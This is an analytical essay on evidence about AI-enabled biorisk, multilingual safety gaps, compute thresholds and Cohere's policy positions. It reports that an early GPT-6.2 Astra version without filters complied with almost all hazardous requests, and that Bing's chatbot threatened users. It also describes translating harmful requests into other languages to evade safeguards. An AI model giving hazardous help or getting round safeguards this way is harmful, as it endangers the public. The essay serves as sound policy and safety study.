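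The paper's argument about expertise has held up better, but LLMs are starting to weaken it. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Moulange expects AI agents to choose and run biological tools for their users and explain the results in plain language. SecureBio tested a related skill in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), asking OpenAI's newest model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, beating the published results in some cases. An attacker who cannot set up a tool may therefore be able to get an LLM to do it, though someone still has to make the resulting design in a laboratory.

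Access to biological tools is not much of an obstacle. Transformer reports that RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience compiled an index of these tools and found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it is open source. Developers therefore do not seem to restrict the more dangerous tools any more than the harmless ones. The index covers only the potential for misuse, so it cannot show how often attempts would succeed.

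### The quality of company tests

Later evidence supports the paper's criticism of poor testing. Six months after the preprint, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined what eight companies had published about their biorisk tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached near-perfect scores on most of the public sets. A low score is reassuring, but a high one is hard to interpret because the questions leave out much of the real work.

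Other tests came with too little detail to judge. Anthropic's planning exercise, for instance, set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet group's score. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether a score could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg accept that companies must keep some details secret for safety, but doubt that this explains all the gaps. They found no published biorisk tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Cohere was not among the eight companies.

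Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Peppin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. But Ho and Berg also thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. The two groups broadly agree about the evidence but differ over what to do while it remains inconclusive. The same disagreement is part of the debate about how much evidence regulation needs.

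The problem remained a year later. Trials with experts are the most informative kind, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that only Anthropic runs them, that they follow no common standard, and that outsiders cannot repeat them.

The AI company Reflection described a small trial of its Beam model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices had five hours to write a plan, with no laboratory work. The comparison group used Kimi K3, a competing model, instead of the internet alone. This is a sensible way to measure what Beam adds to the AI models people already have. But if each company compares its new model only with the latest existing one, every release can look safe while the total uplift over the internet alone keeps growing.

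### Assessments in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the two leading companies no longer described biological misuse as a distant concern. In September Anthropic judged that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people make known weapons. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of its threshold for new kinds of weapon. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic keeps strong biology safeguards on Fable, the version open to everyone. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which uses the same underlying model.

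OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Some of OpenAI's newer tests look more like research than a quiz. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, and another in which it carries out laboratory work on harmless organisms. The second test simulates the laboratory, so it still leaves out the physical work.

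SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra independently and found no large jump in its biological abilities. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly three times the expert average and about three points above GPT-6 Astra, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two other sets of questions.

SecureBio was more concerned about an early version of the model. With its external filters off, this version refused only 2% of requests in a test of hazardous assistance, while earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

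## Evidence-based AI policy and Cohere's positions

Peppin and colleagues wanted rules on biorisk to be based on tested threat models. In his other policy papers, Peppin adds that AI safety work has neglected problems that researchers can already measure, and his main example is language.

### The language gap

Peppin was the lead author of *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), which describes how LLMs are much more capable and safer in a few dominant languages than in the rest. All 16 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab. The paper grew out of *Translating Safety*, a 2024 primer for policymakers by Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues.

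The gap starts with data, because most of the datasets that developers use cover only a handful of languages. The data for the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and to prefer good answers, is almost entirely in English. Machine translation helps, but it depends on having the same text in both languages, and good examples are hard to find. It also makes mistakes, which can remove the harmful meaning that a safety test depends on.

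Safety work has the same bias. Developers mostly teach models to refuse harmful requests in English, and the refusals are less reliable in other languages. People who speak those languages therefore face more risk, and anyone can try to get around a model's safeguards by translating a harmful request.

Standard tests can hide the problem. The lab examined MMLU, a widely used test of what LLMs know, and found that 28% of the questions required knowledge of Western culture and that 84.9% of the geography questions were about North America or Europe. When such a test is translated into Yoruba, it still measures how well a model answers Western questions.

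*Translating Safety* also reports some progress, mostly from the lab's own research. The lab paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and to label each harm as global (recognisable to people anywhere) or local to a particular culture or history. Training a model on the local harms also made it better at avoiding the global ones. In another project, the lab generated examples of refusals, had them translated into 101 languages and trained its Aya model on them. Human experts judged that harmful answers to hostile prompts fell by 78% to 89%, but the general quality of the model's answers fell too.

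The primer recommends that developers work on multilingual safety throughout training, include more languages, hire people from different cultures to prepare the data, and report which languages their models cover. The 2025 paper recommends that policymakers support multilingual datasets, transparency and research. Reporting language coverage is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt, because it requires no new technique.

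Researchers outside Cohere have found a similar gap. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely spoken languages other than English got very little attention. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026) cites Peppin's paper to support the point that companies often add safeguards in other languages late and test them less.

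The gap may also affect biorisk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which covers biological weapons among other dangers, reports early evidence that safeguards can be weaker in languages other than English. It's unclear whether this is due to the models or to the filters that companies put around them, so the forum recommends testing the two separately.

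In his work on language, Peppin accepts a kind of evidence that the biorisk paper found insufficient. Getting a harmful answer out of a model in a neglected language shows how the model behaves, much as a biology quiz does, but not that anyone came to harm or that the answer added anything to what was already online. This matters less for an insult or a biased answer, which can hurt someone as soon as they read it, than for a biological attack, which requires many more steps. If the worry is that a translated request will produce dangerous instructions, the marginal risk needs the same scrutiny in any language.

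### Compute thresholds

The 2023 White House order set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI models in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for general-purpose models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, President Trump revoked the White House order on entering office, and California's governor vetoed a bill that also included a compute threshold.

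Peppin and colleagues make three objections to such compute thresholds. First, more compute does not always make a model more capable. Second, if a rule defines biological models as those whose training data is more than half biological, a developer can avoid it by adding ordinary text until the share falls to 49%, without removing any biological data. Third, biological tools need so much less compute than the largest LLMs that a threshold is impractical for these tools.

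Hooker (2024) makes this case most fully in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", a line quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One reason is that a threshold based on training compute doesn't account for how much better a trained model can do when it uses more computation to answer, for example by reasoning at length or by producing several answers and choosing the best.

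Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turns Hooker's essay into advice for policymakers. The primer names no author but lists Peppin as its contact. It argues that a model's risk depends on its training data, its safety training and where people use it, as well as on compute. It compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by wattage alone, without considering whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

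The primer's evidence that small models can match large ones is weaker than it looks. It points out, for example, that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beats BLOOM, with 176 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ operations, the same as a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. BLOOM is also two years older than Aya 23, so the comparison partly reflects better methods.

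Better methods are a problem for a fixed threshold, though. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a model that has it will fall below the American threshold. Meanwhile, developers keep building bigger models. The primer criticized the thresholds in 2024 because few or no existing models reached them, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

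Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Two months before Hooker's essay, Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute was the best available way to pick out models for further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They presented it as one tool among many, to be supplemented by capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls compute an imperfect proxy, useful at best as an initial filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warns that without such a filter, regulation would be too burdensome for start-ups.

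Cohere's primer doesn't ask governments to stop using compute as a criterion either, but it suggests adding others, such as how many people a model affects. It also suggests replacing fixed thresholds with moving ones that cover the models that score highest on regularly updated benchmarks. A moving threshold would keep up with progress, but ranking a model requires testing it first, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training begins.

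The case for a compute threshold therefore depends largely on what happens to a model that crosses it. If the developer only has to register the model or run more tests, a false alarm does little harm. But compute is too crude a measure to justify restricting the model's use by law. A threshold can also miss dangerous models. The biorisk paper's objection is strongest here, because a biological tool could be dangerous and still fall far below any threshold meant for LLMs. The experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally wanted several types of threshold but disagreed about the role of training compute.

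### How much evidence regulation needs

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for strong evidence before regulating can make that evidence harder to get. It came out two months after the biorisk paper and shares an author with it.

They start with biases in the existing research. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are much harder to study than others. A run of successes can also mislead, as nine successful launches did before the Challenger space shuttle exploded. Companies that regulation would affect also do or fund much of the research. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

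Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing information.

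They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by developers and independent assessors, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and the UK had only one, its AI institute. They defend compute thresholds on the same grounds, since a registration rule that covers the wrong model mainly creates some extra paperwork.

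Their main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues. Bommasani's group argues that the risks behind a "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. This is sensible when a rule would be expensive or hard to reverse, because a government that guesses wrong may burden harmless work and fail to address the real danger. The group wants researchers to catalogue the risks, measure the marginal risk of each, catalogue possible policies, and plan which policies to use under which conditions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites a later article by Bommasani and others, published in *Science*.

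Casper and colleagues reply that these goals are too vague to tell when they have been met, and that industry could use them as an excuse for delay. The last goal could partly address this objection, since a government that decides in advance what evidence would trigger a rule has less room to stall, but the plan would have to name the evidence and the rule.

The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group asks for strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues do not ask for such policies without it. Bommasani and Sanmi Koyejo, another member of his group, also co-wrote the biorisk paper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose three leaders all co-wrote the *Science* article, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

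The argument for process rules is strong on biorisk. Peppin and colleagues could not properly judge Anthropic's test of Claude 3 because the company had not said how many people took part, which a reporting rule could have required. Whether to make the tests themselves compulsory is a harder question. Casper and colleagues would let governments require risk assessments now, while Peppin and colleagues, who include Casper, warn against mandating assessments that lack rigour. A bad test can give false reassurance, but a law could require companies to publish their methods and results without treating a good result as proof of safety. That would give researchers much of what Peppin and colleagues said was missing.

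### Cohere's own positions

Cohere's corporate documents are more dismissive of biorisk than the paper Peppin led. Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (February 2025) describes how the company manages the risks of its models. Cohere names no individual authors in it but thanks researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, Peppin's former employer, for comments. In its announcement of the framework (2025), Cohere states that it is "not focused on speculative risks" and links the framework to commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

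The framework ranks possible harms by how likely and how severe they are in the businesses that use Cohere's models. A discriminatory summary of a job applicant's CV rates high on both. The framework does not rank biological weapons and mentions them only where it explains why Cohere concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". That explanation repeats the biorisk paper's criticism of the research almost word for word and links to the paper without naming it.

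The framework also goes further than the paper. According to the framework, existing research does not systematically compare LLMs with tools such as the internet, but three of the four studies in the paper's table made that comparison. The framework omits the paper's advice to reassess biorisk with each new generation of models.

Cohere considers a model ready for release when its tests show no significant decline from earlier versions. This standard would catch a model that had become more biased or less secure, but not necessarily one that had become better at helping with a weapon, since greater skill in biology would not count as a decline. It is a weak substitute for the thresholds that companies promised at Seoul to set, beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, as Cohere's own primer on compute notes.

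Cohere argues that it poses less risk because it sells to businesses, which control what their staff do with AI. That probably lowers the risk from those customers. However, Cohere cannot see how customers use a model when they run it on their own computers. Its lab has also released the weights of its Aya models, the files that let other people run them.

In March 2025 Cohere answered the US government's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. A.J. Bhadelia, who handled its government affairs in North America, signed the response (2025). Cohere opposes blanket licensing of AI models and approval before release, and wants existing agencies to regulate AI within their own industries. The response links to the primer on thresholds, and in it Cohere objects that US proposals based on fear of the largest models would entrench big companies. Cohere also opposes compulsory disclosure of trade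 secrets and other proprietary information. Depending on how broadly a company defines those terms, this position could block the reporting needed for better evidence on biorisk.

Cohere has been more willing to accept voluntary commitments. In *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025), Cohere announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the European Commission lists it as a signatory. One chapter of the code covers systemic risks from the most advanced models, so Cohere has signed a document that gives such risks more weight than its own framework does. However, that chapter is meant for developers whose models the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, and signing the code doesn't by itself make Cohere one of them.

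The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is voluntary and not legally binding. In it, the government and Cohere agreed to explore the use of AI in public services and defence, and possibly to research the risks and safeguards of advanced models with the UK's AI Security Institute.

By July 2026 Cohere was calling itself a developer of "sovereign AI", which usually means AI that a country or organisation can run under its own control. It used the term when announcing that it had signed another EU code, on marking AI-generated content (Cohere, 2026). Such labelling is one of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend. The term fits Cohere's long-standing practice of selling models that customers run on their own computers, but that practice also means relying on those customers to watch for misuse.

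Peppin is documented as the contact for the primer on thresholds and the lead author of both papers on language, the second of which listed his affiliation as Cohere in May 2025. The framework, the US response and the UK memorandum do not name him. He may have contributed to them, but they are evidence of the company's views, not his.

### Conflicts of interest

The biorisk paper's advice to pay less attention to general-purpose models could mean lighter obligations for Cohere and Mistral AI, whose employees helped write the paper. Cohere employees were also its first and last authors, positions that in computer science usually go to the person who did most of the work and the person who supervised it.

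On the other hand, nine of the 13 authors came from universities or the Ada Lovelace Institute, including Casper, who was about to publish a strong criticism of industry's influence on AI research. Peppin and colleagues also received comments from David Krueger, who co-wrote that criticism, and Richard Moulange, who has since argued for more precaution on biorisk. Krueger and Moulange did not necessarily agree with the paper, but its authors did consult people likely to object.

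The paper also states its authors' employers on the first page. That is better disclosure than in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which, according to Casper and colleagues, did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president at Meta. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had other affiliations but did not name them.

The companies that warn about biorisk have interests too. Anthropic and OpenAI designed and ran many of the tests that support their warnings, and if Cohere is right that strict rules would entrench big companies, those rules could help both companies against smaller rivals.

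None of this shows that a claim is wrong, but it suggests which claims to check most carefully. In the biorisk paper, the main one is the advice to concentrate on biological models, which is the paper's least supported recommendation and the one that would help Cohere and Mistral most. The case against compute thresholds deserves similar care. Cohere argues in its primer that thresholds may be unfair to multilingual models, one of its specialities, because these models need extra compute for each language.
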